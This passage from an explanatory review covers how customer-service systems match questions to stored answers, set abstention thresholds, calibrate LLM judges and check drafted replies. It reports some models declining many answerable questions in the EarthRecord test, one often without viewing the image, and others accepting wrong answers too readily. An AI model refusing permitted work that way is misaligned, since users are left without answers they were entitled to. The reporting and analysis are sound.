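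Adding a fifth judge appears to have cut RAL2M's false acceptances by almost half, but much of that reduction came from accepting fewer answers overall. The figures imply that recall fell from about 63% with four judges to 51% with five. Per 1,000 questions, the service would have sent about 70 fewer wrong answers and 50 fewer right ones. Raising the acceptance threshold of the four-judge version might have had a similar effect without running another model.

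### Debate between judges

In RAL2M's single-round debate, Qwen wrote one sentence arguing that the stored pair suited the question and one arguing that it didn't, then Llama read both and gave the verdict. This nearly eliminated false acceptances, but only because Llama rejected almost everything. It accepted about 7% of the pairs that suited the question, so a service using this method would rarely answer anyone.

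The debate may have been so strict because of its instructions. Hong and colleagues told Qwen to act as a critical service agent, and they describe its task as finding mismatches and missing information. Qwen also had to produce an objection every time, and two differently worded questions nearly always differ in some way that a model can object to.

Longer debates haven't done well on accept-or-reject decisions either. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had small models mark solutions as correct or incorrect against a reference answer. Three judges gave verdicts, criticised one another's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds. Every debate was less accurate than its strongest judge working alone, by 0.7 to 3.3 points in the best run of each kind of debate. A majority vote of three strong judges beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

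The results are more mixed for judging whether evidence supports a claim. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) compared a panel of three copies of one model with a single judge on six benchmarks. The panel was reliably better on two, reliably worse on one, and not clearly different on three. Its scores ranged from 8.5 points higher than the single judge's to 4.4 points lower. Debate may not explain all of these differences, because the single judge was a different version of the model.

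Theorists disagree about whether debate should help. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models each judge as starting with some degree of belief in the right answer and updating it after seeing the others' answers. Under the model's assumptions, that belief stays the same on average from round to round, so any gain comes from the vote, which the judges could have held without a debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares this with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate helps if one response is strongly consistent with the truth, because the judge who gave it can then persuade the others.

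Debate between judges can help a matching service only if they give each other good reasons to change a verdict, such as "The customer said credit, and this answer is about debit." Laddha and colleagues suggest that debate failed in their tests because a bare yes or no gives the models little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge that was right.

### Why GPT-5 did so badly

GPT-5 accepted 61% of the wrong candidates in RAL2M, while Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people on 99 of 100 pairs in the Krites test. The gap is surprising because both models date from 2025 and had to decide whether a stored answer suited a new question. Any explanation is conjecture without a test of the same judge on both sets of questions.

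The most likely explanation is that RAL2M's questions are harder. Hong and colleagues wrote their near misses to resemble the stored questions, while Singh and colleagues sampled pairs from ordinary chatbot prompts and web searches. Many of those pairs may have been obviously different.

Some of RAL2M's labels are also debatable. In its dancer example, a question about a "professional" dancer's pay is labelled a mismatch for an answer about the average dancer, though many people would find that answer good enough. Similarly, in the coronavirus set, a stored answer names a new virus found in two species of bat. It is labelled right for a question about which coronavirus the bats carried but wrong for one about which viruses they carried, though a sensible judge could accept it for both.

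The labels may also be wrong when the search returned a pair other than the intended one. Half the questions were rewordings, but only about 43% of the candidates counted as right, which suggests the search missed the intended pair for about one rewording in seven. If the pair it returned instead also answered the question, a judge would have been marked wrong for accepting it.

The instructions differed too. Singh and colleagues told their judge to compare specific details such as names, places and amounts. In RAL2M, Hong and colleagues told the judge to decide whether the pair was "a perfect match", but also to consider whether the answer "makes progress" towards answering the question, which is a much lower standard. They tuned these instructions on only 80 examples with an older model, GPT-4o-mini. Instructions can matter a lot for some models. Laddha and colleagues found that telling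 Llama-3.1-8B to be lenient cut its accuracy from 87% to 77%, but hardly changed Qwen3-14B's.

GPT-5 may also have accepted matches too readily. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models check feedback on students' programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The models are older than today's, and checking feedback on code is quite different from matching, but accepting what should be rejected is the error that would do the most harm in a matching service.

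Jain and colleagues' remedy was a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least 4 of the 14 judges object. It caught 31% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The number of objections required sets how much weight a wrong answer gets compared with a missed one. A veto is much simpler than RAL2M's ensemble, though a service would need some labeled examples to choose that number. Hong and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

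The best way to find out whether GPT-5's judgments or the benchmark's labels were wrong would be to have people relabel a few hundred of RAL2M's test pairs without seeing the existing labels. If they often agreed with GPT-5 rather than the benchmark, the false acceptance rates for every method, including RAL2M's own, would need correcting.

### A test with real financial questions

An appendix to RAL2M describes a second test that is much closer to a real service. It uses more than 50,000 Chinese question-answer pairs about insurance and other financial services. Fourteen financial experts had verified the pairs. The researchers trained the ensemble on 10,000 simulated questions, then tested it on 2,000 realistic user questions that experts had labeled. They replaced Llama and Gemma with two models that are stronger in Chinese.

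| Method | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity cutoff of 0.85 | 83% | 80% | 0.82 |
| Single model | 78% | 75% | 0.72 |
| Majority vote | 80% | 78% | 0.75 |
| Full RAL2M method | 95% | 94% | 0.95 |

This is the best evidence for the method. The ensemble learned from simulated questions and still did well on realistic ones, so its gains can't all come from recognising how the simulated near misses were written. It also needed far fewer training questions than the English version. Hong and colleagues don't report a false acceptance rate here, but the recall and F1 imply that about 4% of the answers sent would have been wrong.

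The simple cutoff also beat the single models and their majority vote. Hong and colleagues explain that some candidates were only loosely related to the question, which made them easier to reject. A bank whose customers mostly ask distinct questions might gain little from using a small model as judge, or even lose accuracy. It would need to test the cutoff and the judge on its own customers' questions, including enough near misses, such as debit versus credit card fees, to show where the cutoff fails.

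The data are proprietary, although the researchers say they will release them once the paper is accepted. Nobody appears to have independently replicated either test so far. The Chinese test also didn't include GPT-5 or any other large commercial model, so it doesn't show whether one strong judge would do as well as five small ones. The comparison matters because RAL2M runs five models for every question. They can run at the same time, so customers don't have to wait five times as long, but the service still pays for all five. The case for RAL2M is strongest when a hospital or bank has to keep its data on its own computers and can run only small models.

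## Setting the point at which the system declines to answer

When a judge returns a probability that a candidate fits, the service's operators must set the minimum probability for sending the answer. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so a bank and a clinic may choose different ones. Most experiments on this subject tested models that write answers to general questions, so they are indirect evidence about matching.

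### The cost rule

Suppose that sending an answer that fits costs nothing, sending one that doesn't fit costs w, and declining costs d. If the candidate fits with probability p, the expected cost of sending it is (1 − p) × w. The service should therefore send it only if

(1 − p) × w < d, which means p > 1 − d/w

If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as declining, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the optimal rule for pattern recognition systems that can decline to decide, and researchers still call it Chow's rule.

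In Kalai and colleagues' version, a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. Declining therefore scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + L points less. The threshold is L/(1 + L), which is also 0.95 when L = 19.

RAL2M's threshold of 0.5 is optimal only if a wrong answer is twice as bad as no answer, an assumption that is hard to defend for a question about medicines. A service can set a different threshold for each stored answer, such as 0.8 for a branch's opening hours and 0.99 for a drug interaction. The estimated probability that an answer is correct only has to be on the right side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

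The rule assumes that declining always costs the same, which may be untrue if declined questions go to a person, who can also make mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that the output of the whole system is then what matters. If a call costs 1, a wrong answer costs 20 and staff get 2% of these questions wrong, declining costs 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4, and the threshold drops to 0.93.

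### How the mix of questions changes the result

Let a be the share of questions whose candidate fits, t the share of fitting candidates that the judge accepts, and f the share of the others that it accepts. The share of sent answers that are wrong is

(1 − a)f / (at + (1 − a)f)

The following table applies RAL2M's reported results, t = 0.56 and f = 0.139, to 10,000 questions.

| Share of candidates that fit (a) | Right answers sent | Wrong answers sent | Declined | Wrong share of answers sent |
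|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5,320 | 70 | 4,610 | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 4,480 | 278 | 5,242 | 5.8% |
| 0.4 | 2,240 | 834 | 6,926 | 27% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but a user who receives an answer is more than four times as likely to be misled at a = 0.4 as at a = 0.8. A service therefore can't work out how often its answers mislead people from the false acceptance rate alone. It also needs to know a, which can fall suddenly, for example when a bank launches an account before anyone has written answers about it. If t stays the same and at most 5% of the answers sent can be wrong, the judge could accept 11.8% of the wrong candidates at a = 0.8, but only 2.0% at a = 0.4.

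A service can sometimes do better by declining every question. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of w = 20 and a declined question a penalty of d = 1, the total penalty at a = 0.8 is 278 × 20 + 5,242 = 10,802, compared with 10,000 for declining everything. Answering is worthwhile overall only if the share of sent answers that are wrong is below d/w, here 5%. A threshold above 0.5 might achieve that, but the system would decline more questions.

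### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows what happens at every possible threshold. To draw one, staff label a sample of past matches as right or wrong and sort them by the judge's score. For each threshold, they then calculate the coverage and the risk, which is the share of sent answers that are wrong. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions:

| Judge's score | Questions | Wrong candidates | Coverage if the service answers these and all higher-scoring questions | Risk |
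|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 200 | 20 | 60% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 200 | 80 | 80% | 13.5% |
| Below 0.5 | 200 | 160 | 100% | 26.8% |

A manager who wants at most 5% of answers to be wrong might set the threshold at 0.8, where 4.7% are wrong. But if a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as declining, a threshold of 0.95 is better. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.8 adds 200 answers, of which 10% are wrong, and raises the total cost from 760 to 960. The overall error rate stays below 5% only because the higher-scoring answers are wrong much less often.

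A better confidence score makes answers more accurate whatever share of questions the system answers. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined a model's confidence in its answer with a second model's rating of whether the retrieved passages contained enough information. On one set of questions, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of them, its answers were over 5% more accurate with the combined score than with confidence alone.

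The sample must include questions the service should decline. *Split the Labor* (2026) describes a working system for which the researchers could not draw a curve, because their test data left out every case with no determinable answer. A bank would have the same problem if it tested its judge only on questions the store can answer.

It also helps to check whether each refusal prevented a wrong answer or a right one. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls the first kind "correct abstentions" and the second "lost value". In tests on eleven models, a self-questioning method declined 12.3% of questions and reduced wrong answers by 4.2 percentage points, or about a third. If it changed no other answers, roughly two-thirds of the declined questions would have received a right answer. Using the method is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least three times as bad as declining.

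### Whether the scores can be trusted

A judge is well calibrated if about 95% of the candidates it scores at 0.95 fit. Language models are often overconfident. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six open-weight models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the dataset.

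Staff can correct the judge's raw scores by labelling a sample of matches as right or wrong, then fitting a curve that converts each score into the share of matches with that score that were right. The system can use this share as a probability when deciding whether to decline, but the correction doesn't make the judge better at ranking good matches above bad ones.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the model's instructions is simpler but doesn't work reliably. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one would lose between 0.1 and 100. The models declined about equally often whatever the penalty. The researchers then used software to decide when to decline, based on the penalty and each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with high penalties, this improved all ten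 models' scores, but none scored above zero, the score for declining every question, because their stated confidence was still far too high.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models respond much more to the wording of the instructions than to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should raise it.

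Moon also ran a test that resembles matching. Each model received a question, a candidate answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the rule for when to give that answer. The threshold still had almost no effect on the models' choices, although following the rule required only comparing two numbers.

Kalai and colleagues found that stronger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) all declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, they still scored worse than if they had declined every question. It is therefore safer to have the judge return a score and let ordinary software apply the threshold.

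### Methods that promise an error limit

Even with good calibration, the true error rate may be higher than the one staff measured on a sample. Conformal risk control adds a safety margin. The operator chooses a limit, α, on the share of sent answers that are wrong, and a small probability, δ, of exceeding that limit. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applied conformal methods to chatbots, with a score based on how similar a model's repeated answers to the same question were.

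In a matching service, Kotte's version would work like this:

1. Staff label a random sample of past candidates as right or wrong.
2. The software starts with the strictest threshold and counts the accepted candidates, n, and the share of them that are wrong, r.
3. The threshold passes if r + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) ≤ α.
4. The software lowers the threshold step by step until one fails, and uses the last one that passed.

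With α = 5%, δ = 10% and 1,000 accepted candidates, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so at most 1.1% of the sample can be wrong. Even with no errors, staff would need 600 accepted candidates to support a 5% limit and about 15,000 to support a 1% limit. Kotte also tests a formula that accounts for how much the errors vary, which would reduce these numbers to 141 and 700 if there were no errors.

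If many candidates are wrong, no method can keep to the limit without declining a lot of questions. When a share μ of all candidates is wrong, the service must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions, even if the judge ranks every right candidate above every wrong one. With a 5% limit, that is 16% of questions at a = 0.8 and 58% at a = 0.4. A real judge would have to decline more.

The limit on wrong answers applies to the average over all answers. A bank could keep wrong answers to 5% overall while sending them to 30% of the people who ask about credit cards, if few people ask about them. A service can also keep to the limit by declining nearly everything, so *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to also promise that a minimum share of questions will be answered.

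A matching service can use similar methods to decide when to pay for a stronger model. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had cheap models judge which of two replies people would prefer, and passed cases to stronger models when confidence was low. On a set where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, this system guaranteed more than 80% agreement and gave a verdict in almost 80% of cases. A matching service could do the same and send the fallback when even the strongest model's confidence was low.

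### When users' questions change

The standard guarantees and vCache's error limit assume that future questions resemble the sample. Suppose staff calibrate a judge when 80% of candidates fit, so that a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the answer fits. Then the bank launches a new account and only 40% of candidates fit. Even if the judge works as before, the odds at that score fall by a factor of six, to about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance that the answer fits. The service then sends far more wrong answers than staff intended.

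Kotte tested this by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, in 16 cases where the models' error rate was above the limit. The system exceeded the limit in 14 of them. A method that adjusts the threshold after each answer did no better, although it worked well when the questions changed gradually. It also requires knowing whether each answer was right, which a bank often never finds out. In Moon's test, a threshold calibrated on one set of trivia questions and used on another did worse at the 0.75 level than offering the model the words "I abstain".

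*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) found that models were overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question. Including some unfamiliar questions in the calibrator's training data partly corrected this, even when they differed from the ones that came later. A bank could similarly include questions from past product launches in its calibration sample.

Liu and colleagues try to correct for the change by combining labelled old questions with unlabelled new ones. Their practical method is extremely cautious. It guaranteed both an error limit and a minimum coverage in only eight of 1,024 simulated settings, and the guarantees held in all eight. In a test that moved from the question set SQuAD to NewsQA, it gave no guarantee. It also assumes that only the mix of questions changes, so it wouldn't cover a bank that changed the terms of an existing account.

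Staff can find many of these problems by regularly checking accepted matches, but they should also label some candidates the judge rejected, because accepted matches alone don't show whether a has fallen.

### Whether models notice that something is missing

A judge should reject a candidate if the stored answer lacks something the user needs, or if the question omits a detail the answer depends on. Models from 2024 and 2025 were poor at declining in such cases when they had to write the reply.

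Joren and colleagues call a set of passages "sufficient context" if it contains enough information for a plausible answer. They found that adding passages made models decline less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages but only 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% without them and 52% with them. When the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

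Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better when its only task was to judge whether the passages were sufficient. With one example in its instructions, it was right in 93% of 115 difficult cases. This is encouraging for answer matching, where the model also judges without writing. But a model that only matches can't add anything to an incomplete stored answer, whereas models that write can sometimes fill a gap from memory. Those in this study answered 35–62% of questions correctly despite insufficient passages.

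*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but leaves out the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and training models to reason in steps made them 24% worse at it on average. On a set of medical questions, the models almost never declined when they should have. Better instructions helped somewhat.

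*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, 2025) tested over 30 models on passages with deliberately introduced flaws. When a question came with several documents, even leading models recognised fewer than half of the cases where they should have declined to answer. Some models also refused too readily.

In 2026, reasoning still made some models worse at declining to answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models handled unanswerable questions worse than their ordinary versions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on instructions for robots, found that more reasoning made the GPT 5.4 models less likely to decline. On average, the six models tested declined 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object.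 A question about "my card" from a customer with two cards is ambiguous in the same way.

Newer models decline much more often, sometimes too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models about satellite images and included 12 questions that the evidence could not settle. Ten models correctly declined in at least 30 of 36 attempts. But several also declined many answerable questions, as these results for questions that required a map show:

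| Model | Answerable questions declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 8.9% | 75.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.3% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66.7% | 85.4% |

By the cost rule, GPT-6 Astra is a better choice than GPT-6 Sol on these questions if a wrong answer is at least 2.6 times as bad as declining. But Astra declined some questions unnecessarily. It usually declined after two or three steps, mostly without viewing an image. Another model, Opus 5.5, always correctly answered 12 of the 25 questions in the wider set that Astra declined on every attempt.

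Many tests of this kind use questions that researchers edited to make them unanswerable. *EARS* (2026) warns that such questions may not resemble real requests. A service would learn more from questions its own staff had to decline.

### What to send instead of an answer

The best fallback depends on why the judge rejected the candidate.

| Fallback | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
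| Fixed refusal | The store has nothing on the subject | The user has to look elsewhere |
| Clarifying question | The user left out a detail | It takes another message |
| List of near matches | Several stored questions are plausible | The user may pick the wrong one |
| Transfer to a person | The question is personal, urgent or risky | It costs staff time, and the user may have to wait |

To choose between declining and asking a clarifying question, the service needs to judge whether the question can be answered as well as whether the candidate answer is right. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that these judgments need separate scores and thresholds, because neither score alone can limit both kinds of error. If a customer asks "What's the fee on my card?", the question is incomplete, so the service should ask which card. If the customer clearly asks about a credit card and the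 search returns only the debit card answer, a clarifying question would waste their time.

Asking a useful question is a separate skill from declining, so *Abstain-R1* (2026) scores models on both. In a matching service, a model that writes its own clarifying questions could reintroduce invented text. For example, "Is this for one of our fee-free cards?" implies that the bank has such cards. Staff can avoid this by approving a clarifying question for each group of similar answers, such as "Is this a debit card or a credit card?", and having the model choose only from those questions.

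A list of near matches lets the user make the final choice. It works best when the stored questions make the differences obvious, because a customer in a hurry may tap the first one that mentions cash abroad. If the service transfers the user to a person, it should pass on the original question and the rejected candidate so that the user doesn't have to explain the problem again.

A better fallback also justifies a stricter threshold. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a refusal that sends the customer to a phone queue, the threshold is 0.95. If the customer can instead answer a clarifying question with one tap, and this is a fifth as bad as the phone queue, the threshold rises to 0.99.

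## Designs that allow some writing: quotation, templates and checking after the fact

A strict matching service declines many questions, and it can't explain why the bank charged a customer £2.50 yesterday. A service can answer more questions if the model writes part of the reply, but the more the model writes, the less the software can guarantee about the reply.

| Design | What the model adds to the reply | What software can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
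|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an approved reply | Nothing | Staff approved every word | The reply doesn't fit the question |
| Filling a template | At most a name, date or amount | The wording around the slots | A wrong value or the wrong template |
| Extracting a passage | Nothing, but it decides where the passage starts and ends | Every word is in the source | The passage leaves out a condition |
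| Writing with quotes | The claims | The quotes are exact | A quote doesn't support its claim |
| Drafting, then checking | Everything | The draft passed a check | The check misses a false statement |

### Approved replies and templates

Parlant, a framework for building customer-facing AI agents, lets developers choose how much an agent may write. Parlant's *Message Generation* describes a "strict" mode, in which the agent only selects from canned responses, and a "fluid" mode, in which a language model generates the message. A "composited" mode mixes canned and generated text. Parlant's *Canned responses* recommends starting with strict mode for high-risk uses.

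Strict mode gives the same guarantee as answer matching and has the same risk of false acceptance. But the agent can follow a procedure over several messages, such as asking for a recipient's name and an amount before a payment.

Developers can restrict an agent to approved answers for certain requests, such as refunds, and let it write freely the rest of the time. The guarantee of an approved answer then depends on the software recognising those requests. If it misses a refund request because the wording is unusual, the model may write the reply itself.

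A template is an approved reply with slots for details that vary. In an example from Parlant, the agent confirms a refund with a fixed sentence and a slot for the transaction ID. If the ID is missing, the software disqualifies the response. This rule checks that a value is present, but not that it is correct.

A bank could answer a customer's question about yesterday's charge with the template "We charged you [fee] for the cash withdrawal you made on [date]." If software fills both slots from the account records, the model writes nothing, although the software could still look up the wrong transaction. If the model fills the slots from the conversation, it could get the fee or the date wrong.

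Staff can read every stored answer, but a template may produce too many messages for them to read. Three slots with 20 possible values each allow 20³ = 8,000 messages, some of which may be false. A template such as "The fee for a [card] in [country] is [amount]" is safer if the software takes all three values from a single row of an approved table.

### Extracting exact passages

A model can also select a passage from an approved document, such as a bank's terms and conditions. Software then sends the passage only if it appears word for word in the document. The bank doesn't have to write question-and-answer pairs, but nobody has approved the passage as an answer to any particular question.

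An exact quotation can mislead if it leaves out relevant information from elsewhere in the document. Ryanair's refund policy, which Amazon researchers used as a test case, begins by ruling out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Later it lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. If one of those passengers asked about a refund, a system that quoted only the opening rule would give the wrong answer. Someone writing a stored answer could include the exceptions.

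### Writing with a quote for each claim

With quotation, the model writes its own explanation and attaches an exact quote to each claim, so that the reader can check the claim without opening the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on this task, using four American clinical guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A language model wrote 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections of the guidelines: a request for a fact, a question about a particular patient, and a question about how to discuss the subject with a patient.

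For each question, every model received the same guideline sections, which a separate model had chosen by reading short summaries. This method found the section the question was based on about 92% of the time, while an embedding search included it in the top five results 80% of the time. The models had to answer in two or three short sentences, using only the sections provided, and put a short quote after each claim.

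The researchers then checked the answers in four stages:

1. A language model picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. Software checks whether each claim has a citation.
3. Software looks for the quoted words in the cited section. It ignores differences in capitals and formatting, and allows an ellipsis.
4. A language model judges whether the quotes support every point in the claim. It sees only the question, the claim and the quotes.

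The percentages below are shares of all the claims each model made, so they show how many claims are left after each stage.

| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quote | Has full support | Has full support after a search for better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
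| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The best model, GPT-5-mini, fully supported 78.3% of its claims. Claude Opus 5 gave exact quotes for 98.0% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1%. In one answer, it recommended telling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote supported the dose and the purpose but didn't mention 12 weeks.

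Most of the failures were additions like this one. Claude Opus 5 made 401 claims where the quote was exact but didn't fully support the claim. Of these, 347 added something that wasn't in the quote, and another 40 made a recommendation sound stronger than the guideline did.

The missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had read. When a second model searched those sections for passages on the unsupported points, Claude Opus 5's rate rose to 85.1%. Software confirmed that the new passages were in the guidelines, but no separate judge checked that they supported the claims, so the true figure may be lower. Even so, Claude Opus 5 probably failed to quote the right passages more often than it invented facts.

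Part of the problem was that the instructions asked for a "short" quote. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a quote that supported every point in the claim, GPT-5-mini's rate rose to 88.6% and Claude Opus 5's to 54.0%, although GPT-4.1-mini's fell to 8.3%. Claude Opus 5 also wrote long sentences, which need more evidence. Its quotes fully supported 59% of claims under 25 words but only 28% of claims with 35 words or more. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 5 at every length.

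The rates also depend on the judge. Two of the researchers labelled 70 examples without seeing the main judge's verdicts. They agreed with all 30 verdicts of full support, but thought four or five of the 30 verdicts of partial support were too strict. Another judge, Grok 4.3, found full support for 66% of GPT-5-mini's quoted claims, compared with 79% for the main judge.

A quote can therefore be accurate without adequately supporting the claim it accompanies. Software can confirm a quote with a text search, but deciding whether it supports the claim requires a judgement about meaning, much like deciding whether a stored answer fits a question. A misleading quote could also pass the text search if an ellipsis hides a word such as "unless".

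A service could show only the claims that pass every stage. With the original instructions, that would remove almost two-thirds of Claude Opus 5's claims, many of them true. It might also remove a warning but keep the advice the warning applied to. The remaining claims could still be wrong if the guideline was out of date.

### Checking a finished draft

The least restrictive design lets the model write the whole reply and checks it before the user sees it. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version, in which a small model is trained to read the question, the retrieved passage and the draft. The small model checks whether the passage is unhelpful or the draft doesn't reflect it. If it finds either problem, the system can search again, write a new draft or withhold the answer.

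Each new attempt gives a false answer another chance to pass the check. Suppose the model always answers a certain question wrongly, and the check passes each false draft with an independent probability of 10%. After ten drafts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

A claim-level checker examines each statement separately. VerifAI, an open-source search engine for biomedical questions, writes an answer that cites a research abstract for each claim. A smaller model then labels the abstract as supporting the claim, contradicting it or providing no evidence. Its developers, Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, report 89% accuracy on 122 test pairs in *VerifAI* (2026). But of the 27 claims that the abstract contradicted, the checker labelled four as supported and two as "no evidence".

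The checker did much worse on HealthVer, a set of health claims that people had checked against research papers. A version with slightly more training was right only 52% of the time and recognised 27% of the contradicted claims. Shared vocabulary and implied contradictions can mislead the checker. For example, it found "no evidence" for or against a claim that semaglutide's most common side effects were cardiovascular, even though the abstract described them as gastrointestinal.

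*LEAF* (Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that runs three searches for each statement in a draft and passes the draft only if the evidence supports every statement. It was tested on two sets of medical questions with known answers. Of the drafts it passed, 96% had the right answer on BioASQ, but only 73% did on PubMedQA. Llama 3 70B, the model that wrote the drafts, answered 61% of the PubMedQA questions correctly without the check. These figures imply that the checker passed about 40% of the wrong drafts and rejected 30% of the right ones. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

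### Translating the draft into logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use formal logic to compare a draft with an organisation's written rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the product works. A language model first translates the rules into logical statements, which staff can review and correct. When a chatbot drafts a reply, three language models separately translate the question and the draft into premises and a conclusion. If the translations disagree, the system normally reports that the text is ambiguous. Otherwise a solver, a program that works out which statements can be true together, compares the premises and conclusion with the rules.

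Suppose a bank's rules set a £2.50 fee for debit card withdrawals abroad and a 3% fee for credit cards:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example of a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P imply C | "With your debit card, you'll pay £2.50." |
| Invalid | M and P imply that C is false | "With your credit card, you'll pay nothing." |
| Satisfiable | C could be true or false | "You'll pay £2.50." (The customer hasn't said which card.) |
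| Impossible | P contradicts M | "As your credit card has no fee, you can withdraw any amount for free." |

The solver can catch mistakes that a language model would miss. In one example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park where low-season entry costs $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%, so the total is (22.50 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75. A chatbot therefore says the budget is too small. But visitors can also buy $15 of credits for $9, which lowers the senior discount to 25%. The price before tax becomes 28.125 + 10 − 15 + 9 = $32.125, and the total is $35.34, which the senior can afford. The solver found this exception, but two language models accepted the chatbot's wrong answer.

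AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud business, advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. In the research paper, the score above 99% is for what An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong drafts passed / all drafts checked) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

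A checker that rejected everything would score 100% on this measure. Amazon's passed only 169 of the 1,131 right drafts, or 14.9%, and its ordinary accuracy was 42.4%. The researchers ran other checkers on the same test, in which about a third of the drafts were wrong:

| Checker | Right drafts passed | Wrong drafts passed | Wrong share of passed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
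| Three language model judges, all agreeing | 32.4% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 86.3% | 21.1% | 10.8% |
| MiniCheck | 84.4% | 34.9% | 17.0% |

Amazon's product passed the fewest wrong drafts of these five. But the answers it passed were only slightly less likely to be wrong than those passed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, which passed almost four times as many correct drafts. Amazon tested its own product and its competitors itself, and nobody appears to have published an independent test. The researchers also made the wrong drafts by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition, so a chatbot's real mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

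Amazon's checker performed well in a test where a model revised rejected answers up to ten times. The source documents couldn't answer 14 of the test questions, and after the revisions the checker passed an answer to one of these. Of the four other checkers compared, three passed answers to all 14 and one passed answers to nine.

Having people correct the translated rules also helped. On 62 test items about Ryanair's policy, several hours of corrections raised the share of right answers that passed from 25% to 45.5% and cut the wrong answers that passed from two to none. However, the test included only 18 wrong answers, and the people correcting the rules had used some of the test items while doing so.

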